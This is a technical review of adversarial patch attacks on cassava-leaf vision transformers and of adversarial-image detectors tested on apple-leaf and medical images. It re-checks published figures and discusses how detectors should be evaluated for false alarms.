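According to the abstract, four patches reduce the robust accuracy of most transformers to nearly zero. This is true of ViT-S and of the even smaller ViT-tiny, which fell to 1% in a separate experiment. The claim is somewhat exaggerated for DeepViT and Simple-ViT, and wrong for DeiT and ViT-B. ViT-B, which was also the most accurate before the attack, still labelled nearly 40% of the photographs correctly.

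Wu and colleagues define robust accuracy over the images that a network labelled correctly before the attack, but their figures look like shares of all test images. When they tested patches made for Simple-ViT on ViT-B, robust accuracy was 84.7%, just under ViT-B's clean accuracy of 85.1%. If the patches had so little effect, robust accuracy under the paper's definition should be close to 100%.

Random placement did almost as well as the scoring method. With four patches, the difference was at most 3.9 percentage points, and on ViT-S random placement was slightly better. The figures also vary between tables by about as much as the claimed improvements. With one patch, the complete attack leaves ViT-B with an accuracy of 66%, 67.7% or 67.8% in different experiments, while Patch-Fool leaves it at 68.8%. The patches clearly reduce these networks' accuracy, but there is little evidence that the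 agricultural features in the score contribute much. A tester with limited time could place patches at random and use the time saved for more steps or more trials.

The comparison with convolutional networks is harder to interpret. ViT-S and ResNet-50 had the same clean accuracy, 73.5%, and are similar in size, although Wu and colleagues list ResNet-50 at 98 million weights, about four times the usual figure. One patch reduced accuracy to 28.9% for ViT-S and 56.5% for ResNet-50, or 40.6% for ResNet-50 with a simpler gradient-based placement. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' findings on ImageNet. But one patch reduced the accuracy of another convolutional network, ResNet-34, to 17.1%, lower than any of the five transformers in the table.

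Wu and colleagues also report that their patches transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. Patches barely transferred between transformers, where accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of its clean level. But patches from three different transformers reduced ResNet-34's accuracy to 17.0%, 17.1% and 17.2%, the same as the attack made for ResNet-34 itself. Patches made for another network would be unlikely to work that well every time, especially since patches computed for ResNet-34 but placed at random only reduced its accuracy to 57%. Perhaps only the positions came from the transformers, and the program recomputed the colours on ResNet-34, which would make this a white-box attack rather than transfer. That would also explain how a method that needs attention scores can choose a position on a network that has none, which Wu and colleagues don't explain.

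### Do field photographs resist attack?

Wu and colleagues designed their attack because existing ones seemed weak on cassava. They suggest that complex textures, irregular leaf shapes and mixed backgrounds act as a natural defence, and state that Patch-Fool and LaVAN could not bring accuracy below 50%. But in their own results, Patch-Fool with one patch left Simple-ViT at 47.7% and DeepViT at 44.4%. There is still a large difference between datasets to explain, since one Patch-Fool patch left DeiT-B at 19% on ImageNet and a DeiT of the same size at 58% on cassava.

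The photographs may be the reason. So may the number of labels, because ImageNet's 1,000 categories give an attacker many more wrong answers within reach than cassava's five. Or the attack may have been weaker. The whole-image attacks in the same study suggest that it was:

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | PGD, first table | PGD, second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 50.7% | 56.8% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
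| VGG-16 | 75.8% | 63.9% | 70.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% |
| Simple-ViT | 75.0% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B | 85.1% | 65.8% | 74.4% | 57.1% | 69.6% |

BIM did less damage than FGSM on six of the eight networks in the study, and PGD did less than FGSM on ResNet-50 and, in one table, on ViT-B. At the same budget, both should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM. A step size that is too small could cause this, or different budgets for different attacks. Wu and colleagues don't state the step sizes or numbers of steps for these attacks. The only budget they mention is 1/255, for a PGD image in an illustration.

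The PGD results in the two tables also differ by up to 20 points. If the figures are shares of all test images, the first table shows VGG-16 as more accurate under attack than before the attack. The same table lists under ResNet-18 the patch results that appear elsewhere under ResNet-34.

Wu and colleagues do give settings for the patches. They used 200 steps with a step size of 0.2, close to the settings of Fu and colleagues. They don't say whether they kept the colours within the valid range. It is also unclear whether their version of Patch-Fool combines the two parts of the loss correctly. In Fu and colleagues' own test, combining them incorrectly left accuracy at 63.5% instead of 19%.

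Running the same attack program on ImageNet would help to show why the results differ. If it lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to about 19%, the program would be sound, and the difference would come from the cassava photographs or their labels. Without that check, the claim that field photographs protect a classifier is unproven, and a developer shouldn't count on it.

### One disease makes up most of the test

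Because mosaic disease dominates the test set, overall accuracy hides large differences between classes. Wu and colleagues report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success for each class. Their attack success is 100% minus robust accuracy, so it seems to count leaves that the network misclassified even before the attack. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the loss of accuracy by the clean accuracy.

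| Class | Share of test images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success, as published | Attack success, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial blight | 5% | 56.2% | 40.5% | 59.5% | 28% |
| Brown streak disease | 10% | 70.6% | 52.1% | 47.9% | 26% |
| Green mite damage | 11% | 68.5% | 39.0% | 61.0% | 43% |
| Healthy | 12% | 63.1% | 10.2% | 89.8% | 84% |
| Mosaic disease | 61% | 96.4% | 86.4% | 13.6% | 10% |

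The correction assumes that the published figures are shares of all images in each class. This assumption fits the figures well, because their average weighted by class size is 66%, which matches one of the figures given for ViT-B under one patch.

Mosaic disease alone accounts for 53 of those 66 points. If every class counted equally, accuracy would fall from 71% before the attack to 46% after it. This average is a better summary for a grower whose plants might have any of these problems.

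Wu and colleagues link vulnerability to small class size. Mosaic disease, the largest class, fits this pattern, but healthy leaves are the second-largest class and by far the easiest to attack. After the correction, bacterial blight, the rarest class, is among the harder ones to attack. The network may default to the most common label, mosaic disease, when the evidence is unclear. This would make a mosaic diagnosis harder to change and a healthy leaf easier to misclassify as mosaic. Retraining the network on equal numbers of images from each class and repeating the attack would test this explanation.

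In this experiment the patch mainly caused false diagnoses of disease, which could lead a farmer to pull up healthy plants. Hiding mosaic disease from the classifier was much harder. We can't tell which diseases the healthy leaves were mistaken for, because the published breakdown of errors is unreliable. Wu and colleagues write that 2,320 photographs of bacterial blight were still classified correctly, but the test set has only 218. The number would fit mosaic disease, which has 2,631 photographs, so the labels may be mixed up.

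### From a digital square to a printed sticker

Wu and colleagues pasted all their patches into image files and left printed patches to future work. They also altered the patches digitally before pasting them back in the same place. With one unaltered patch, ViT-B's accuracy was 67.7%. It rose to 72.7% when they rotated the patch by 15 degrees and to 71.5% when they resized it by a fifth, so the attack lost roughly a quarter of its effect. Changing the brightness by a fifth made almost no difference.

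An attack with a real sticker would be harder. Each of these patches was made for one photograph, but an attacker has to print the sticker before anyone takes the picture. Each digital patch also exactly covers one of the transformer's squares. A sticker of the right size placed at random would line up with the grid in only one of 256 positions, and would usually overlap four squares. If an 800-pixel photograph spans 20 cm of plant, the patch is 4 mm wide and each of its coloured dots is a quarter of a millimetre across. The dots blur together if the grower takes the photograph from farther away.

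Printed patches can still work on other objects. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a review, explains that printing and re-photographing largely destroy changes spread across the whole image, while a patch can survive because its changes are strong. The sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) made a classifier label a photograph of a table as a toaster with 99% confidence. Karmon and colleagues note that patches of this kind needed to cover about 10% of the picture to be reliable, five times the area of Wu and colleagues' four squares. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker that goes on the camera lens instead of the object.

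To make a patch that survives, the attacker averages the loss over many photographs x and many random changes t in position, angle, size and light:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[J\big(A(x, \delta, t),\, y\big)\right]$$

The operation A applies the changes to the patch and pastes it into the photograph. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* that patches computed digitally may lose strength once printed. *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection* states that a small shift in viewpoint or partly covering the patch often cancels its effect.

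No one appears to have published a test of a printed patch on a leaf or a living plant. The closest test is in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), which tried patches in a mock shop on systems trained to detect snacks and fruit. Fruit on a shelf stays still under constant light, so success there is weak evidence that a patch would work on a cassava leaf moving in the wind.

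*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* tests attacks first in the laboratory and then in the field, and a plant study could do the same. Stickers on a stop sign produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen in 100% of laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. For plants, the laboratory test would vary angle, light and distance one at a time, with the leaf held flat. The field test would add curled leaves, wind, shade and several phones. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* lists sensor noise and JPEG compression among the things a physical patch must survive, so the pictures should go through the app's normal upload.

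A test that puts a patch on real leaves would need a control sticker of the same size and similar colours, but with a random pattern, because any sticker hides part of the leaf and looks out of place, and either effect could change the diagnosis without an attack. The tester would photograph each leaf bare, with the control and with the computed patch, using the same phone and light. An attack should count as successful only on leaves that the classifier diagnoses correctly both bare and with the control. The tester should also count leaves instead of photographs, since twenty pictures of one leaf are not twenty independent trials.

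## Building a detector for adversarial images

An attack that changes a classifier's diagnosis also changes the numbers inside the network that produce the diagnosis. A detector is a second, much smaller model that uses those numbers to decide whether an incoming photograph is adversarial. If it flags the photograph, the service can ask the grower for another one instead of returning a diagnosis. Luo and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on their apple-leaf networks. One scored at least 0.987 out of 1 in every test, while another, which had beaten it on standard image collections, scored as low as 0.571.

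### From attacked images to a decision

Building a detector requires examples of normal and adversarial images. The normal ones should be photographs that the classifier labels correctly but was not trained on, because training photographs would appear unusually typical when run through the classifier. The builder then attacks copies of these photographs and discards any that the classifier still labels correctly, since those aren't adversarial. Luo and colleagues appear to have skipped this last step. They reused the test sets from their attack experiments, in which a random half of the 634 photographs had changes of up to 1/255, whether or not the changes altered the diagnosis.

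In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) added a third group of images, normal pictures with random noise about as strong as the attack, and counted them as normal. Without this group, a detector could learn to flag every altered picture, including a grainy one from a cheap phone. Luo and colleagues don't mention any noisy images, so we can't tell from their results whether their detectors can distinguish an attack from noise.

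The next step is to run every image through the classifier and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. One layer of VGG-16 alone has 4,096 of them. That is a lot for a small model to learn from a few hundred photographs, so most detectors first condense the activations into a few features, f₁ to f_n. A logistic regression then combines the features into an estimated probability q that the image is adversarial:

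$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_n f_n)}}$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose there are two features, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and that their weights are −2 and 1.5 and b is −1. An image that is average on both features gets a q of 0.27. If the first feature is one standard deviation below average and the second is one above, q rises to 0.92.

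Finally, the builder chooses a threshold for q. A threshold of 0.5 suits a test set in which half the images are adversarial, but a service that rarely receives adversarial images would need a higher threshold to avoid constant false alarms. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a survey of defences by Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), therefore includes both the share of attacks detected and the false-alarm rate among the vital measures of a detector. Many studies instead report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

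Miller and colleagues also describe anomaly detectors, which can be built without examples of attacks. A builder could make one from a single feature by flagging any photograph whose value for that feature is more extreme than that of 99% of normal photographs. The false-alarm rate would be about 1%, at least for photographs similar to those used to set the threshold, but the builder would still need attacked images to measure how many attacks the detector catches.

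### Density

The first feature that Feinman and colleagues proposed measures whether an image resembles the training images that share its label. They assume that real images of one class occupy a small region of all possible images. They also assume that an attack moves an image out of its own region and across the boundary to another class, but not as far as that class's real images. A scabbed leaf altered to pass for black rot would then be labeled "black rot" but have few real black rot images near it.

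They measure nearness in the network's last hidden layer, where they expect the classes to form simpler shapes than they do in pixel values. The kernel density of an image x with predicted label t is

$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here φ(x) is the list of activations in that layer, and X_t is the set of training images with label t. Each training image adds a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if the image is near x and close to 0 if it is far away.

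Suppose that σ is 1 and that only three training photographs show black rot. A genuine black rot leaf lies at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from them, so its density is (0.779 + 0.368 + 0.018)/3, or 0.39. The altered scab leaf lies at distances of 2, 2.5 and 3, so its density is 0.007.

The minus sign seems to be missing from the formula Luo and colleagues print. Without it, the genuine leaf would score 19.5 and the altered one 2,892, so the "density" would rise with distance. This is probably a misprint. Even if their program had the same mistake, logistic regression could partly correct for it by giving the feature a weight of the opposite sign.

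The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. If σ is too small, the density drops to almost nothing between training images, and if it is too large, every image looks typical. The best value depends on the scale of the activations. A later study, described below, tuned σ separately for three image collections and got 0.26, 1.0 and 3.79. Luo and colleagues used 1.2 for all their networks.

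Computing density takes only one run of the classifier, but the detector has to store the activations of every training photograph. For VGG-16 and the roughly 2,537 apple photographs in the training set, the activations take up about 42 MB if each number takes four bytes. That is larger than the whole AgriScan app, so a phone app might store activations for only some of the photographs.

### Uncertainty

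Density fails if the attack carries an image very close to real members of the wrong class. For these cases, Feinman and colleagues added a measure of how unsure the network is, which relies on dropout. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Normally all units are on when the network is in use. Feinman and colleagues left dropout on, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the answers varied:

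$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert p_i - \bar{p} \rVert^2$$

T is the number of runs, pᵢ is the list of probabilities from run i, and p̄ is the average of those lists. The formula adds up the variance of each label's probability over the runs. If four runs give "diseased" probabilities of 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90, the variance for that label is 0.00005. If they give 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the variance is 0.075, which is 1,500 times as large.

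The two features complement each other, as shown by an experiment with BIM on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, 83% of the altered images had a higher uncertainty than the originals, and 76% had a lower density. When it continued well past that point, only 4% had a higher uncertainty, but 99% had a lower density. Pushing an image far beyond the boundary makes the network more certain of its wrong answer, but also moves the image into a region with few real images.

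Across all the attacks tested, a logistic regression on both features reached an AUC of 0.93 on handwritten digits, 0.90 on photographs of house numbers and 0.86 on CIFAR-10.

*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, criticises the method because it works only on networks with dropout. This limitation may affect the apple-leaf results, because the standard ResNet-101, unlike VGG-16, has no dropout layers, and Luo and colleagues don't mention adding any. Without dropout, all 50 runs would give the same answer, so the uncertainty would be zero for every photograph. The perfect scores on ResNet-101 may therefore come from density alone.

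### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argue that density can miss differences in how an image's neighbours are arranged. They illustrate this with a normal and an adversarial point that have the same density, 0.92, and the same average distance to their neighbours. The normal point's neighbours spread out in few directions, while the adversarial point's spread out in many.

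Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) puts a number on this. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times the area, and so about four times as many neighbours if they are evenly spread. In a solid block, it takes in eight times as many. The dimension m follows from the growth in volume V as the radius r increases:

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

A quadrupling gives ln 4/ln 2, which is 2, and an eightfold increase gives 3. With a limited number of images, Ma and colleagues estimate the dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image and its k nearest neighbours:

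$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

If three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, dividing by the largest distance gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1, whose logarithms are −1.386, −0.693 and 0. The average is −0.693, and minus its reciprocal is 1.44. For distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, the same calculation gives 7.12. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension, because in a space of many dimensions most of the volume lies near the outer edge.

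Luo and colleagues' version of this formula appears to lack the reciprocal. It would give 0.69 for the first set of distances and 0.14 for the second, which reverses the order.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have a higher LID than normal images. An attack can change every pixel value independently, so it can move an image in directions in which real images don't vary, and the neighbours of the altered image are likely to come from several classes. To keep the calculation fast, they look for neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images instead of the whole collection. They calculate one LID value for each layer of the network and pass all of them to a logistic regression. Their 12-layer network for CIFAR-10 gave 26 values per image, because they also counted simple operations such as ReLU as layers. LID separated adversarial from normal images only in the fully connected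 layers near the end, and best in the last one.

### Activation patterns

In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) keep the list of activations instead of condensing it into one or two numbers. They hypothesize that attacks work by producing activation patterns in the late layers that natural images don't produce. The final layer wasn't trained on such patterns, so its output is unreliable.

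They record the outputs of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged, and reduce each output to a few levels. With a single threshold of 0.5, the activations 0, 0.3, 2.1 and 0.8 become the code 0, 0, 1, 1. With thresholds of 0.25, 1 and 2, they become 0, 1, 3, 1. A support vector machine (SVM) then compares the code c of a new image with stored codes cᵢ from training:

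$$f(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c - c_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b$$

Each stored example has a weight αᵢ from training and a label yᵢ, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether the example was adversarial. The sum is a weighted vote in which the nearest examples count most, and its sign gives the classification.

Quantising the activations is meant to make the detector harder to evade. Most small changes to a pixel leave the code unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Lu and colleagues found that their detector did about as well on CIFAR-10 as an earlier one that used the exact activations, as long as both were tested on the attack they were trained on.

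They also found that adversarial images are easier to detect when the classifier is confident of the wrong label. DeepFool, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, was the hardest to detect because it disturbs the activations so little.

### Results on apple leaves

Luo and colleagues built detectors from four sets of features: density with uncertainty, LID, quantised activations, and raw activations. They took density and both kinds of activations from the second-last layer, uncertainty from the final softmax, and LID from all layers. They used a logistic regression for the first two sets and an SVM for the activations.

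They tested each detector by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the 634 images into five parts of about 127, training on four parts, testing on the fifth, and repeating until every part had served as the test set. For every score in the table, the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, so the scores don't measure how well the detectors work on attacks they weren't trained on.

| Features | Healthy or diseased, range | Average | Four labels, range | Average |
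|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | 0.998–1 | 0.9995 | 0.987–1 | 0.998 |
| Quantised activations | 0.737–0.984 | 0.918 | 0.756–0.957 | 0.895 |
| Raw activations | 0.732–0.962 | 0.912 | 0.696–0.898 | 0.806 |
| LID | 0.571–0.807 | 0.681 | 0.604–0.793 | 0.676 |

Each range covers 16 tests, one for each pairing of the four networks with the four attacks.

Luo and colleagues don't name the metric for these results. They report accuracy in their later experiments on other attacks, while Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues report AUCs. The scores suggest accuracy. An accuracy on 634 images must be a whole number divided by 634, and only about 63% of three-decimal numbers match such a fraction. Of the 104 scores below 1, 94 match, compared with about 66 expected by chance. AUCs would match only about as often as chance, because an AUC compares every adversarial image with every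 normal one, about 100,000 pairs.

If the scores are accuracies, the lowest result for density and uncertainty, 0.987, means eight errors in 634 images. The lowest for LID, 0.571, means 362 correct answers, compared with about 317 from random guessing.

Pictures of the same leaf may have ended up in both the training set and the test set, which could partly explain the near-perfect scores for density. An unaltered test picture with a near-duplicate in the training set would have a very high density, making it easy to tell from an altered one. A grower's photograph would lack this advantage because it has no near-duplicate in the training set. Near-duplicates would help LID much less, because a batch of 100 contains only about 4% of the training photographs.

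Quantised activations beat raw ones in 26 of the 32 tests, including all 16 with four labels. Lu and colleagues suggest that quantising removes small differences unrelated to an attack, so the SVM is less likely to mistake them for a pattern. With up to 4,096 activations per image and only about 507 images to learn from in each round, there would be many accidental patterns to find. The quantised version did worst on C&W in seven of its eight sets of tests. This fits the experience with DeepFool, which also looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

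### The same detectors on medical images

Ma later led a similar study of medical diagnosis, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019). The team fine-tuned separate two-label ResNet-50 networks to find eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. They used the same four attacks as Luo and colleagues. With a budget of 1/255, the three multi-step attacks brought accuracy below 1%.

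The attacked images were easy to detect. Density alone reached an AUC of at least 99.3% in all 12 combinations of collection and attack, and a random forest using raw activations reached at least 98.6%. The table compares the AUCs, in percent, of density and LID on these collections and on the three standard ones from the 2018 study by Ma and colleagues.

| Images | Density, single-step attack | LID, single-step attack | Density, C&W | LID, C&W |
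|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 78.1 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 82.4 | 91.4 | 98.9 |
| House numbers | 70.4 | 97.6 | 87.4 | 97.6 |
| Retina | 100 | 94.2 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Chest X-ray | 99.3 | 78.4 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Skin | 100 | 64.8 | 100 | 95.9 |

LID detected adversarial images better than density on every standard dataset, but density did better on every medical one. On the standard datasets, LID also beat a combination of density and uncertainty against all five attacks in the study.

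The medical study explains why detection was easy with examples of what the networks respond to. In an altered picture of a cat, the network's attention moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In the altered medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The inner layers' responses to medical images were also simple patterns that covered a small area, so a small disturbance stood out. These observations come from a handful of pictures, and the study did not measure how often they hold.

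PlantVillage photographs might behave the same way, since each shows one leaf on a plain sheet. A field photograph with soil, stalks and other leaves is more like the cat image, so density may separate attacked from normal images less cleanly there. Repeating the detection test on field photographs, such as the cassava collection, would show whether it does.

Raw activations worked much better for detection in the medical study than on apple leaves, perhaps partly because there were fewer of them. The second-to-last layer of the medical networks had only 128 units, so a detector had far fewer accidental patterns to learn from. The skin detector reached an AUC of at least 98.6% after training on just 426 normal photographs and their altered copies.

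### Why LID did badly on apple leaves

LID's result surprised Luo and colleagues, who concluded that leaf images have different intrinsic characteristics from the standard ones. The medical results show that density can beat LID on other specialised images too, so the reversed ranking is not limited to one program or to apple leaves. But they don't show that the images are the cause, because the networks and the number of labels also differed between studies. The apple and medical studies both fine-tuned large networks with few labels, while the 2018 study used small networks of 5 to 12 layers with ten labels.

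The low LID scores are harder to explain. Part of the gap between the apple and medical results comes from the metric, because a detector's accuracy is lower than its AUC. If the scores of normal and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.88. Converted to AUC in this way, the apple results for LID range from about 0.60 to 0.89. In the medical study, LID's AUC was at least 0.92 on the attacks that take many steps.

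The small batches can't be the whole reason, since all three studies calculated LID in batches of 100. Larger batches might have helped, because Ma and colleagues got better detection on the standard collections with batches of 1,000. They also tuned the number of neighbours and settled on 20 or 30, while Luo and colleagues don't report how many they used.

Having few labels doesn't explain it either. LID worked well on medical networks with two labels, and its average on apple leaves was almost the same with two labels as with four.

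LID has detected changes nearly as faint as those allowed by a budget of 1/255. On CIFAR-10, it reached 98.9% against the C&W attack, which typically changed each value by 1.7/255.

Another possibility is that the apple detectors had too many features for their few training images. ResNet-101 has over a hundred layers, each with its own LID value, and most of those values are probably of little use for detecting an attack. If this were the main problem, VGG-16 should have done better because it has far fewer layers, but its average over both versions was 0.67, against 0.70 for ResNet-101.

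The order of the results suggests a problem with the program or its settings. In the medical study, LID detected FGSM less well than BIM and PGD on all three collections, and in the 2018 study it detected the single-step attack less well than BIM run for its full number of steps. On apple leaves, it detected FGSM better than both BIM and PGD in all eight networks. Different step sizes in the attacks could also cause this, and Luo and colleagues don't state theirs. The missing reciprocal is a less likely cause. If the program also omitted it, the program would output the reciprocal of each LID value, and logistic regression could undo most of the damage by reversing the signs of its weights.

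LID also has weaknesses on standard images. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found it ineffective on adversarial images computed for a different network. That doesn't explain the apple results, because Luo and colleagues computed every attack on the network they were testing.

The simplest check would be to run the apple-leaf LID program on CIFAR-10 with the network and attacks of the 2018 study. If it scored far below the published 98.9% for C&W, the program would be at fault. If it matched that figure, a second run on apple leaves, with batches of 1,000 and a range of neighbour counts, would show how much of the gap is due to the leaves themselves. Someone who needs a working detector now has little reason to wait for these results, since density did better than LID on both leaves and medical images and is simpler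 to calculate.

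## Finding out whether the detector can be relied on

The detector that combines density and uncertainty scored at least 0.987 on apple leaves, but under easy conditions. It had seen the same attack in training, half the test images were adversarial, none had added noise or blur, and no attacker tried to avoid detection. A developer should test how the detector performs when each of these conditions changes.

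### Attacks that were not in the training set

Luo and colleagues also trained density-and-uncertainty detectors on one attack and tested them on the other three. When the training and test attacks were both among FGSM, BIM and PGD, accuracy was at least 0.988 in 46 of 48 tests. C&W images were harder to detect. The table gives the accuracy of detectors trained on FGSM, BIM or PGD when tested on C&W images.

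| Network | Healthy or diseased | Four labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.622–0.768 | 0.802–0.805 |
| Inception V3 | 0.819–0.840 | 0.800–0.826 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.957–0.961 | 0.953–0.957 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.994–0.995 | 0.976–0.986 |

A VGG-16 detector trained on BIM had the lowest score, 0.622, when tested on C&W images. If half the test images were unaltered, as in the other experiments, and the detector raised no false alarms, it caught only 24% of the C&W images. Detectors trained on C&W had perfect scores in 23 of 24 tests on the other attacks, and scored 0.983 in the remaining one.

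Luo and colleagues don't explain the difference, but earlier results on CIFAR-10 suggest a reason. C&W images tend to lie just past the boundary between two labels, where the network's predictions are uncertain. Feinman and colleagues found that 92.9% of them had higher uncertainty than the original images, compared with the 4% mentioned earlier for BIM run well past the boundary. A detector trained on such BIM images can therefore learn to treat unusually low uncertainty as a sign of attack and then classify a high-uncertainty C&W image as normal.

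A made-up example shows why this failure could occur in only one direction. It uses the logistic regression described earlier, with a constant of −1 and a weight of −2 for density. The weight for uncertainty is −1.5 after training on BIM and 1.5 after training on C&W. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the last two columns give the estimated probability that the image is adversarial.

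| Image | Density | Uncertainty | Detector trained on BIM | Detector trained on C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average normal image | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| BIM image | −2 | −1 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| C&W image | −0.75 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The BIM image has such a low density that the detector trained on C&W flags it despite its low uncertainty. The C&W image is less extreme, and the detector trained on BIM classifies it as normal.

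The differences between networks fit this explanation. ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 normally have no dropout layers, so their detectors, the two that scored above 0.95, may have relied on density alone. Inception V3 and VGG-16 normally have dropout. Repeating the test on VGG-16 without the uncertainty feature would show whether the explanation is right.

Ma and colleagues saw a more extreme failure on CIFAR-10 when they trained an uncertainty detector on a single-step attack and tested it on BIM run for its full number of steps. The AUC was 0.0265, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the detector scored nearly all the attacked images as more normal than the normal ones.

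The scores of 1 for detectors trained on C&W may be too high. On the four-label VGG-16, such a detector scored 1 on FGSM images, while the detector trained on FGSM scored 0.987. It would be odd if training on a different attack improved the score. More likely, the photographs used for training were reused in the test, since Luo and colleagues describe cross-validation only for the same-attack experiment.

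Adding more attacks to the training set can make a detector worse. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, varied how far past the boundary C&W pushed each image. On CIFAR-10, a LID detector trained only on images just past the boundary caught 89% of such images, while one trained on a mixture of five distances caught 45%. A developer who trains on several attacks should therefore still keep at least one out of training and test on it. For a leaf detector, the test should also include patches, which Luo and colleagues didn't try, and budgets other than 1/255, the only one they tried.

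### Noise, blur and compression

Luo and colleagues' test had no noisy copies in either group, so a detector that flags every disturbed image would have scored well.

Ma and colleagues counted noisy copies as normal, as Feinman and colleagues had done. For most attacks, both teams matched the average size of the noise to the size of the attack. On handwritten digits, 92.2% of FGSM images had a higher uncertainty than their originals, but only 79.5% had a higher one than their noisy copies. So some of the difference between attacked and clean images comes from disturbing the image at all.

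Neither team tested blur or compression, and both are common in leaf photographs sent from a phone. A leaf detector's normal group should therefore include mild versions of the corruptions used in the mango test, and JPEGs saved with the app's settings. Testers should report the false-alarm rate for each type separately, because a detector could flag every misty picture and still have a low average rate.

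Unaltered field photographs belong in the normal group too. PlantVillage photographs show picked leaves on plain backgrounds, so a density detector built on them might flag an unaltered photograph of a leaf that is still on the tree.

The attacked and normal pictures should also be saved, compressed and resized in the same way. Otherwise, the detector may respond to differences in how the files were prepared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes a similar problem with a detector for handwritten digits. The detector relied on the outermost pixels, which are nearly always black in normal digits but were usually slightly brighter in attacked ones. The same method did not detect attacks on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no black border.

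### False alarms among thousands of uploads

Almost none of the photographs sent to a real service would be adversarial. If a share p of uploads is adversarial, and the detector catches a share d of them and has a false-alarm rate f, the share of flagged images that are really adversarial is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose that one upload in 10,000 is adversarial, and that the detector catches every attack but also wrongly flags 0.5% of clean images. For every 10,000 uploads, it flags the adversarial image and about 50 clean ones, so only 2% of its warnings are correct. A service that receives 250,000 photographs a day, the most that Plantix can process, would get 25 correct warnings and about 1,250 false ones. For half the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. One attack in 10,000 is also a high estimate, since nobody has documented a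 real attack on a plant disease app.

Luo and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and it can't be calculated from their accuracies. The lowest accuracy, 0.987, corresponds to eight errors, which could be missed attacks, false alarms, or a mix. If all eight were false alarms, the rate among the roughly 317 unaltered photographs was 2.5%, or about 6,300 false alarms a day at 250,000 uploads.

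A perfect score doesn't settle the matter either, because 317 photographs are too few to measure a rate this low. The highest false-alarm rate that would still give no false alarms in n photographs at least 5% of the time is

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 317 photographs the limit is 0.94%, nearly twice the rate in the example above. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. If the photographers took three nearly identical pictures of each leaf, the test would cover only about 106 leaves, and the limit would rise to 2.8%.

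A tester needs about 600 independent normal photographs without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. The larger number is almost ten times the size of the whole apple collection. An operator can gather that many photographs more easily than a researcher can, by running the detector silently on real uploads for a few weeks and counting the flags. If attacks are as rare as they seem, nearly all the flags will be false alarms.

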